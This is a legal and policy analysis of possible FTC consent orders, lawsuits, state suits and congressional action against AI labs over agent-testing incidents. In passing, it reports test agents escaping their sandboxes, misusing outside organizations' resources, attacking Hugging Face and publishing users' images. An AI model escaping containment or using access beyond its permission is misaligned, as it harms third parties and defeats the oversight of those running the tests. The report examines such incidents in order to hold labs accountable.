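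Ferguson's FTC recently used this procedure in an AI case. Cox Media Group and two other firms had sold a marketing service called "Active Listening," which supposedly used AI to target ads based on what people said near their devices. The FTC (2026) alleged that the firms had deceived their customers, and it finalized the orders on August 27. *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the firms must pay $930,000 in total and that the FTC received only two public comments. An order against OpenAI would attract far more comments, though these rarely change a settlement.

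The FTC's standard term for these orders is 20 years, and the term can restart if the agency later sues the company for a violation. An order from 2027 would last until at least 2047. No lab can predict what its products will look like by then, or who will run the FTC. Ferguson could agree to a fairly mild order that a much stricter successor would enforce, so a lab has good reason to fight over the wording even under an administration that favors AI.

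A later FTC can also loosen or cancel an order, as Ferguson and Meador did when they canceled Rytr's. But the company can't count on that, and in the meantime it usually has to keep records, file compliance reports and tell the FTC about major corporate changes.

### How a deception case can lead to safety rules

A consent order can tell a company to stop lying and also restrict conduct that is legal in itself. Courts allow such restrictions if they are reasonably related to the violation. The FTC calls this "fencing in," and it is meant to keep a company that has broken the law from doing the same thing in a slightly different way.

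D-Link's 2019 settlement shows how useful this can be. The judge had dismissed the unfairness claim, leaving several deception claims, but D-Link still agreed to a full software security program. It had to look for security flaws before releasing a product, monitor products afterwards and accept reports of problems from outside researchers. An independent assessor would check the program every two years for ten years.

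The FTC therefore used a case that was, by then, mostly about D-Link's claims to impose rules on how the company designed and tested its products. It could try the same with an AI lab. If OpenAI had exaggerated how well it contained its agents, an order could require better containment as well as more accurate advertising. The agency wouldn't first have to prove that the attack on Hugging Face injured consumers.

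But D-Link agreed to those terms, and a lab might refuse them. A judge could also decide that rules for training and testing were too loosely related to a misleading sentence in an advertisement.

### Assessors and executives

FTC orders on data security often require the company to hire and pay an outside assessor, who typically reports every two years on whether the company is following its security program. These assessments have not always been strict in practice. Under an earlier FTC order, Facebook's assessor, the accounting firm PwC, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working during a period in which the company knew that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

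The FTC began tightening these terms in 2019. In many newer orders, the agency can approve or reject the assessor. The assessor must identify the evidence behind each conclusion and can't rely only on management's assurances. The company must also give the FTC the assessor's working papers on request.

Many orders now require a senior executive to certify every year that the company has complied, which gives that executive a personal reason to check that this is true. The FTC went further in its case against the alcohol delivery company Drizly, where the order also bound the chief executive personally. He had to set up a security program at certain companies he ran in the future, even if he left Drizly.

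An assessor of a frontier lab would need rare skills. Someone who can check whether a company encrypts credit card numbers may not be able to judge whether a sandbox can contain a capable model. METR has the relevant experience but has already worked for both labs on their incidents, so the FTC might doubt its independence. The agency could require two assessors, one for ordinary data security and one for AI, though the second would still be hard to find.

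### Deleting data and models

The FTC's harshest privacy orders make companies delete models they trained on data they shouldn't have had. In 2021, the agency settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, even though it had promised to delete them. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

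The reasoning is that deleting the data alone would let the company keep much of what it had gained. The FTC says it has stopped Everalbum, Ring, Edmodo, Avast and Kurbo from training AI on "ill-gotten data." It took all five actions before Ferguson became chairman.

The same remedy would cost a frontier lab far more. Everalbum lost some specialized software, while OpenAI might lose a model that millions of people and businesses rely on. If OpenAI had used that model's answers to train later models, the FTC would have to decide whether OpenAI should delete those models too.

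The FTC would first need evidence that the lab had obtained or used the data improperly. The 53 occasions on which OpenAI's agents posted users' images don't by themselves show this, because OpenAI says users could opt out of having their uploads used for training. The images could have been in the dataset legitimately, even though the agents should not have published them. The case for deletion would be much stronger if some of the images came from people who had opted out.

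Even then, the FTC could choose a milder remedy than deleting the model. It could require OpenAI to delete the images, stop using them in future training and show that its opt-out system works. Deleting a leading American model would be almost impossible to reconcile with the administration's goal of winning the AI race.

### What an order against a lab might contain

A consent order for OpenAI or Anthropic would probably combine terms from older cases about advertising, privacy and security. Some would overlap with what the labs have agreed with the White House:

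| Possible term | Closest precedent | What the lab has already promised the White House |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading claims about safety, containment or privacy | Evolv | Nothing comparable |
| Specific safeguards for testing agents | D-Link | Minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Regular reports by an outside assessor | Newer data security orders | An external auditor by December 31, 2026 |
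| Prompt reports of serious incidents to the FTC | Newer data security orders | Nothing in the December commitments, though the White House demanded immediate disclosure in October |
| Yearly certification by a senior executive | Newer data security orders | A planned board committee meeting to review compliance |
| Deletion of improperly used data, and perhaps of models | Everalbum | Nothing comparable |

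The White House commitments and an FTC consent order overlap most in their use of auditors. A lab could ask the FTC to accept its White House auditor as the assessor under the order, which would save money and make a settlement easier to reach. But the White House commitments set no deadlines for the auditor, and a lab that fired one over a critical report would mostly risk embarrassment. Under a consent order, the lab would have to give the FTC the report on time and could face penalties if it didn't.

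An auditor under the White House commitments can look at model safety as a whole, while an FTC assessor would check only what the order covered. If the case were about misleading privacy claims, the assessor might never look at whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The White House audits could be broader but still have less effect.

A consent order could also slow the release of new models. The D-Link order required testing before release, and a lab under a similar requirement might have to postpone a launch if it found a serious flaw. Curi reports that Ferguson agrees that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems, so he might accept a duty to test. He would probably resist a term that made the lab wait for the FTC's approval, because that would turn it into the AI regulator he says it shouldn't be.

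Most of the terms in the table would affect only how a lab tests its models and what it says about them, although Anthropic has warned investors about design changes. An order might change a product's design if, for example, it required an agent to ask permission before sending a customer's files anywhere.

### Why the terms have to be specific

The FTC's data security orders used to be about as general as an order telling a lab to contain its agents safely. That changed after LabMD, a medical testing company, challenged one.

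A billing manager at LabMD had installed LimeWire, a program for sharing files with strangers, on a work computer. This exposed a file with 9,300 patients' personal information, which a security company found in 2008. The FTC issued a complaint in 2013. An administrative judge dismissed it, but the commissioners overruled him in 2016 and ordered LabMD to set up a security program that was "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

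In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, threw out the order. The court assumed that LabMD's carelessness had been unfair, but objected that the FTC hadn't told the company to stop doing anything specific. The FTC had instead demanded a new security program that met what the court called "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness."

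The judges explained the problem by imagining a later dispute. The FTC claims that LabMD has violated the order by leaving out a security measure. The FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable program needs the measure, and LabMD's testifies that it doesn't. The order doesn't mention the measure, so a judge can't punish LabMD for leaving it out. If the judge added it and the same dispute then arose over another measure, the court would end up managing LabMD's computers.

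This would be even worse with AI agents, because experts disagree more about how to contain them. The FTC would need terms that someone could check. For example, it could require a lab to:

- disconnect test machines from the internet unless a named manager approves the connection in writing;
- check the disconnection before each test of a model's hacking ability;
- keep a complete log of what the agent does, and have someone review it within a week;
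- notify any outside organization whose systems the agent enters within three days of discovering it.

Terms like these would have caught Anthropic's misconfiguration, or at least reduced the time it took to notice, which was months. But specific rules go out of date. By 2035, a lab might be testing agents in a way that makes a rule about internet connections useless, and it could follow the order perfectly while creating a new danger. The FTC's newer orders partly address this by also requiring companies to review risks every year and update their safeguards. That requirement is easier to defend alongside a list of definite ones, but a judge might still find parts of it too vague.

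The FTC could also ask to modify the order, though this takes time and the company can object. The October CIDs may matter here, because staff can't write detailed safeguards without knowing how the labs test their models.

*LabMD* isn't binding in California, and a lab that signs a consent order gives up its right to appeal. But if the FTC imposed an order after an administrative trial, the lab could appeal in any circuit where it does business. OpenAI and Anthropic have customers in Georgia, so they could try to appeal to the court that decided *LabMD*.

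### A lawsuit

If a lab refused to settle, the commissioners could vote to sue it, either in an administrative case or in federal court. In an administrative case, a judge inside the agency hears the evidence and the commissioners decide any appeal, after which the company can go to a federal appeals court. Companies understandably dislike this route because the commissioners would be ruling on a case they had voted to bring. In federal court, the FTC can ask a judge for an injunction, which is an order to stop or change certain conduct.

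FTC cases are slow both in the agency's own administrative process and in federal court. LabMD's administrative case took almost five years from the complaint to the appeals court's ruling. A fairly ordinary case in federal court was somewhat quicker but still took more than two years. The FTC sued Doxo, an online bill payment company, in April 2024 over misleading advertising and fees. Law360's *Doxo To Pay FTC $2.1M Over Misleading Ads And Fees* reports that Doxo and two founders settled for $2.1 million after a judge had ruled partly for the FTC earlier in 2026.

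A suit against OpenAI would be harder than that, because the company has more money and the law on AI is less clear. The FTC would have to explain to a judge how agents escape from a sandbox, and both sides would probably call experts. The FTC would also have to hand over some of its own records.

A lawsuit would affect the lab long before a verdict. The complaint would be public and would probably quote messages from the lab's employees. Business customers might ask whether the allegations were true, and executives might have to testify in open court. For a company selling shares, the filing could do more damage than the eventual order.

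If the FTC won, the judge could impose many of the terms a consent order would contain without the lab's agreement, though those terms would have to be specific. If it lost, the ruling could make later cases against AI companies harder, including those brought under a future administration. If the FTC cares about preserving its powers, it may therefore prefer a modest settlement to a trial. The lab would also have a reason to settle, since a ruling that Section 5 covers careless testing would encourage more cases.

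### Getting money back for customers

For decades, the FTC sued in federal court to recover money that companies had taken from their customers. It relied on Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets a court issue "a permanent injunction." The Supreme Court ended this use of Section 13(b) in 2021 with *AMG Capital Management*, a case about Scott Tucker's payday lending business. Lower courts had ordered Tucker to pay about $1.27 billion for misleading borrowers. The justices reasoned that an injunction controls what a company does in the future and doesn't include repayment for the past.

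The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19. If a company hasn't violated a specific FTC rule, the agency must first win an administrative case and get a final order, then show a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent." The FTC could meet that standard against a lab that knowingly lied about its product, but it would struggle to against one that connected a test machine to the internet by mistake.

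The FTC can also get money from companies through settlements, as it did with Cox, or by working with states, which have their own consumer protection laws. In November 2026, Family Dollar agreed to a $63 million settlement with the FTC and 17 states over allegedly deceptive prices, with repayments and discounts for shoppers (Gunn, 2026, *Family Dollar agrees to repay overcharged shoppers, offer discounts*).

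Refunds would be hard to calculate in an AI case anyway. A shopper charged more than the shelf price lost the difference, but it is much less obvious what a ChatGPT subscriber lost if OpenAI exaggerated how safely it tests its models. People who use the free version paid nothing.

### Penalties for a first violation

The FTC normally can't get civil penalties for unfair or deceptive conduct alone, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744* explains. If OpenAI deceived all its customers, for example, the FTC couldn't get a civil penalty unless a more specific law applied.

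The main exception is for companies that break a specific rule or statute. Amazon's settlement over Prime included a $1 billion penalty on top of refunds because Congress had passed a separate law on online subscriptions. National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) lists that law among those that allow penalties, along with the rules on telemarketing and fake reviews.

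A few of these rules could apply to an AI lab. One restricts collecting data from children under 13. Another requires certain companies that keep people's health records to report breaches, which could matter now that ChatGPT can answer questions about users' medical records. Nobody has reported that rogue agents exposed those records, but if agents did expose them and the rule covered the feature, OpenAI could face penalties even without an earlier order against it.

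The FTC can also seek penalties from a company if the agency had already condemned the same conduct in another case and the company therefore knew it was illegal. Crowell & Moring's *How Much Could Violating a FTC Rule Cost You "$50,120 Per Violation"?* describes how the FTC sends companies notices of such decisions, for example about false claims that people can make money. The earlier decision can't be a consent order, and the FTC's AI cases have ended in settlements, so the agency has no decision about AI safety to put in a notice.

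### Penalties for breaking an order

Once a company is under a final FTC order, it can face civil penalties for violating that order. eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) puts the maximum at $53,088 per violation. The FTC would normally have raised that figure for inflation in January 2026, but the White House canceled the increase for every agency because a government shutdown had prevented the release of the October 2025 price data, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026).

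The total penalty depends mostly on how a court counts violations. Suppose OpenAI had already been under an order not to disclose users' images without permission. If a court counted each of the 53 occasions as one violation, the maximum would be 53 × $53,088, or about $2.8 million, which is a negligible sum for OpenAI.

Suppose a lab under an order sent a million customers a false statement about its safeguards. If each message counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be about $53 billion. If the lab instead failed to set up a required safeguard for 100 days, each day could count as a violation, and the maximum would be about $5.3 million. Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* notes that the daily count applies when a company continuously fails or neglects to obey an order.

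Courts decide how much of the maximum penalty to impose by considering whether the company acted in good faith, how much harm it did, what it gained and what it can afford. In a 1981 case, a federal appeals court agreed that Reader's Digest had violated an FTC order almost 18 million times by mailing people imitation checks and similar promotions. At the maximum of $10,000 per violation, the company would have owed about $179 billion, but it had to pay $1.75 million, or about ten cents per item.

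### The Facebook settlement

Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 is the best-known example of what can follow a consent order. In 2011, the FTC accused the company of telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly sharing it. Facebook settled under an order that became final in 2012. The company paid nothing, but it had to stop misleading people about privacy and submit to outside assessments.

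The FTC began looking at Facebook again in March 2018, after news reports that Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on as many as 87 million users. The FTC concluded that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by misleading people about who could see their information. In July 2019, the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. A judge approved the settlement in April 2020.

Facebook also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board and accept stronger outside assessments. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance every quarter and could face penalties for a false certification. The White House commitments on AI also include an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but no comparable certification or penalties.

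Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the Facebook settlement because they thought it was too weak, objecting that it left Facebook's business model alone and released the company from other possible claims. Facebook's share price had risen when the settlement amount was first reported, which suggests that investors had feared worse.

No AI lab could face a penalty like that in its first ordinary Section 5 case, because the FTC can't seek penalties without an earlier order or a specific rule. Even with one, a $5 billion penalty would require about 94,000 violations at the current maximum for each. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to be under FTC orders, but some of their competitors are. Meta is still under the Facebook order, Google has been under a privacy order since 2011, and SpaceX owns both xAI and X, which is under an order from its time as Twitter. If the investigation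 spread to those companies, the FTC might be able to seek penalties from them for conduct that wouldn't lead to a penalty for OpenAI.

A first consent order can therefore look weaker than it is. If OpenAI settled by promising to be more accurate about safety and paid nothing, the press would probably call the settlement lenient. But for the next 20 years, any FTC willing to enforce the order could impose penalties if OpenAI broke that promise.

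### How the outcomes compare

| Outcome | Legal difficulty (author's assessment) | Fit with administration policy (author's assessment) |
|---|---|---|
| Silence or a closing letter | Very low | Mixed: it burdens nobody, but weakens the claim that existing law is enough |
| A public report | Low, though the FTC would probably need new Section 6(b) orders | Good |
| A consent order about advertising or privacy | Low to moderate | Very good |
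| A consent order with detailed rules for testing agents | Moderate if the lab agrees | Fair, as long as the rules don't delay releases much |
| A consent order that deletes a major model | High | Very poor |
| A lawsuit over false safety claims | Moderate | Fair |
| A lawsuit over careless testing | High | Poor |
| A multibillion-dollar penalty for a first violation | Very high, unless a specific rule applies | Poor |

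## Pressure from the states and Congress

At least ten states have sued OpenAI since June 2026, and Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Neither the states nor Congress can order the FTC to bring a case. But the states can win remedies that the FTC can't easily get, and congressional committees can question FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson under oath about why he hasn't done more.

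### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. In June, its Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and failing to warn people of its dangers, in violation of the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. He also called the release of ChatGPT a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the public. The case was in federal court for part of the summer, but a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

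On September 28, Uthmeier asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the injunction would stop the company from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that Uthmeier relies heavily on the summer's break-ins in the motion and also accuses OpenAI of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company."

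No ruling on the motion appears to have been public by early December. A county judge might well hesitate to halt model development in California, especially since most of the incidents investigated by late September weren't known to have harmed anyone. An order about minors in Florida would be a much smaller step.

### The eight suits of October 14

On October 14, the day the FTC sent its first demands to the labs, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states share the same lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, but each state filed in its own courts. Nobody has reported that the states coordinated with the FTC.

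The states mainly claim that OpenAI told users, especially parents, that its products were safe when they weren't. Their examples include ChatGPT encouraging suicide and violence, feeding delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. The states mention rogue agents too, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its agents.

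Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) says the states are demanding strong safeguards. State consumer protection laws generally allow penalties for a first violation, which the FTC usually can't get. The suits appear to be at an early stage in all eight courts.

Seven of these eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Counting Uthmeier, so are eight of the ten who have sued. The White House would therefore have trouble dismissing the suits as a Democratic campaign against American AI, and Ferguson would have trouble explaining why the FTC found nothing worth pursuing when Arkansas and Iowa did. But the group is still small compared with the 42 attorneys general who took part in similar litigation against Meta in 2023.

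### California's suit over Hugging Face

On November 16, California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the suit closest to what the FTC is investigating. It concerns the attack on Hugging Face and how OpenAI tests its models.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI had deliberately left out or removed protections that it builds into its public models. According to the complaint, OpenAI also ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. California calls all this "entirely foreseeable."

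California is suing OpenAI under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He is also seeking civil penalties, which under the unfair competition law can reach $2,500 per violation. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major lab has found. The case was a few weeks old in early December, and no judge appears to have ruled on it.

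California can avoid the weakest part of an FTC case, which is proving that the attack injured consumers. A nuisance claim concerns danger to the public, so Bonta can argue that OpenAI's way of testing threatens everyone who depends on computer networks. California courts have accepted ambitious nuisance claims before. In 2017, an appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a nuisance by promoting lead paint for use in homes, and the companies later settled for $305 million. But lead paint was still on people's walls, while OpenAI can argue that the attack is over and it has since improved its safeguards.

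California also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI "assured the public" that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. If OpenAI falsely told customers the same thing, the FTC could use the statement in a deception case.

### What the state suits change for the FTC

The states can use their lawsuits to demand documents from OpenAI and question its executives under oath. They could then share what they learn with the FTC, unless a judge's confidentiality order prevents it. Iowa's claim could be especially useful because its lawyers will need to find out how OpenAI tests agents. OpenAI will also have to keep its answers to the states and the FTC consistent.

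The states might finish before the FTC, but probably not soon. The attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023 didn't settle until August 2026. Florida's request for an injunction is more likely to produce an early ruling, which could affect how people interpret Section 5. Florida law requires judges to give "great weight" to how the FTC and federal courts interpret that section, so a decision that OpenAI's safety claims were deceptive under Florida law would make a similar federal case seem less novel.

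The FTC's position can also affect state cases. If the FTC announced that an accident during testing isn't unfair under Section 5, OpenAI's lawyers would quote the announcement in Florida. TechFreedom's *DOJ RFI on State Laws Having Significant Adverse Effects* (2025) sought to give the federal view more weight by urging the administration to press courts and legislatures to interpret state unfair competition laws in line with the FTC Act.

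Ferguson could also treat the suits as a reason to do less. His agency has shrunk and ten states are already pursuing OpenAI, so he could leave the issue of children and chatbots to them and concentrate on a narrower subject such as privacy. That division of labor would make sense for OpenAI but not for Anthropic, because none of these suits names it. If the FTC left everything to the states, Anthropic might face no consumer protection case.

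### Whether a federal settlement would bind the states

An FTC consent order doesn't stop a state from suing the same company under its own laws. Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC covered facial recognition, among other things. Texas still sued the company over facial recognition in 2022, and Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion in 2024.

A company that wants to settle the federal and state cases together has to persuade the states to sign too. After hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, the company settled jointly in 2019 with the FTC, another federal agency and 48 states. Indiana and Massachusetts did not join, and Equifax paid each of them more than $18 million the following year.

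OpenAI would presumably prefer a joint settlement to ten separate ones. The FTC might too, because the states could supply the penalties. But each state would want something in return for signing, and California and Florida have asked for far more than new wording in an advertisement. Waiting for them could delay a federal settlement by a year or more.

A federal case can limit what states do. Once the FTC has sued a company under the federal rule on children's online privacy, states can't file new suits against it under that rule until the case ends, though they can still use their own laws. A state judge may also refuse to make a company refund the same customers twice. In *General Motors v. Abrams* (1990), a federal appeals court in New York accepted that an FTC consent order could override a conflicting state law, but found that the state's law on defective cars didn't conflict with the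 order.

Most AI safety terms in an FTC order seem unlikely to conflict with state law. If the FTC required OpenAI to review its test logs weekly and California required daily reviews, the company could obey both by reviewing them daily. A conflict would be more likely if a federal order expressly allowed something a state had banned.

### The argument that state action is unnecessary

The investigation could also help the administration argue that states should stay out of AI, because officials could say that a federal agency is already dealing with the problem nationwide. President Trump's December 2025 order aimed to replace differing state AI laws with national rules. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* reports that an earlier draft included a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court.

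The argument has some merit, because ten courts could easily give OpenAI ten different sets of instructions, and labs don't build a separate model for each state. A federal investigation that includes Anthropic also makes it easier to answer OpenAI's complaint that the states are singling it out.

But the argument has persuaded few of the people it needs to. Bonta sued a month after news of the FTC's subpoenas, so he clearly didn't see them as a reason to wait. An open investigation has no legal effect on a state lawsuit, and a judge would have little reason to pause one for a federal case that may never be filed. A finished consent order, even a mild one, would strengthen the argument.

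### What Democrats can do from January

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on November 3. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) gives them at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats.

The most immediate change is in the congressional committees, where Democrats will choose the subjects of hearings and decide when to issue subpoenas, starting in January. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) lists oversight of the FTC among the Senate Commerce Committee's likely priorities. Frank Pallone, who is in line to lead its House counterpart, wants to "rein in Big Tech." The lawyer Omer Tene told Bracy to expect intense scrutiny of what the FTC "chooses not to do."

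Congressional scrutiny would make it much harder for the FTC to drop the investigation quietly. A committee could ask Ferguson every few months whether the investigation was still open, and it could request the files. The FTC's confidentiality rules don't let it withhold a company's documents from a congressional committee, though it has to tell the company about the request. Committees can also skip the FTC and subpoena OpenAI, Anthropic or METR directly, and FTC lawyers would have access to anything disclosed at a public hearing.

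Not all of this pressure would push Ferguson toward a tougher case. Democrats who think the administration is punishing Anthropic for its politics may ask about the timing of the FTC's demands to the company's executives. He could have to defend the investigation against criticism that it is too hard on Anthropic and too soft on the other lab.

Congress also sets the FTC's budget. Democrats could offer money for the technical staff an AI case would need, or restrict the agency's other spending. The Senate confirms commissioners, and Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, notes that the new majority will be able to block Trump's nominees. If Trump fired Ferguson, he could promote the other commissioner, Mark Meador, but would struggle to get an outsider confirmed. That gives him a small extra reason to keep Ferguson. Democrats could demand Democratic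 seats in exchange for confirming a Republican, but Trump could fire the Democratic commissioners immediately.

### What Congress can't force

None of these powers lets Congress make the FTC sue anyone. The commissioners decide whether to bring a case, and they answer to a president who can dismiss them.

Even getting information can be slow. If the FTC refused to hand over a staff memo recommending a lawsuit, a committee could hold Ferguson in contempt, but the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute him. The committee could sue instead. The House subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel, Don McGahn, in April 2019, and he didn't testify until June 2021. On that timetable, a fight that began in early 2027 would end after Trump left office.

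The budget also gives Congress little precise control over the FTC. Spending bills need the president's signature, and Congress can more easily forbid the agency to do something than make it do something well. In 1980, lawmakers let the FTC's funding lapse during a dispute over its powers, and it closed for a day. Another lapse now would mostly help the companies under investigation by interrupting the agency's work.

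Too much pressure from Congress could damage a case. In 1966, a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against the food company Pillsbury because senators had sharply questioned the agency's chairman about the case while it was pending before the commissioners. This problem arises when commissioners act as judges, so Democrats can press Ferguson fairly freely during the investigation but would have to be more careful if the FTC began an administrative case.

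### The three AI bills

Congress could also change the law. Members have put forward three major bills on advanced AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. As of early December, none was law, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

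The FTC would therefore not become the country's AI safety regulator under any of them, and Ferguson says he doesn't want it to. It would keep its power to sue labs that lie to customers. But if it brought an ambitious unfairness case about testing, the labs would cite the FTC's own 1980 statement on unfairness and argue that the new regulator was now responsible for the problem.

None of the current bills would override stronger state laws. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* explains that the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would have overridden state safeguards. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, calls her bill "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

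Passing any of these bills will be hard. With 54 senators, Democrats would need six Republicans to overcome a filibuster. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) also notes that Trump keeps his veto, and overriding it would take 13 Republican senators and about 35 House Republicans. Still, Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports that Shakeel Hashim expects a bill on advanced models to pass in early 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it. The journalist Casey Newton is more cautious because Congress debated social media for years after 2016 without passing meaningful regulation.

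Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, it might not affect the FTC's investigation much. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the government would almost immediately get emergency power to halt a dangerous model. If Trump signed it in March 2027, the main rules would begin in September 2028, around the time the FTC would be ready to sue if it moved as slowly as it did against Amazon. Until then, Section 5 and the state laws would remain the main ways to hold a lab responsible for misleading its customers or testing its agents carelessly.
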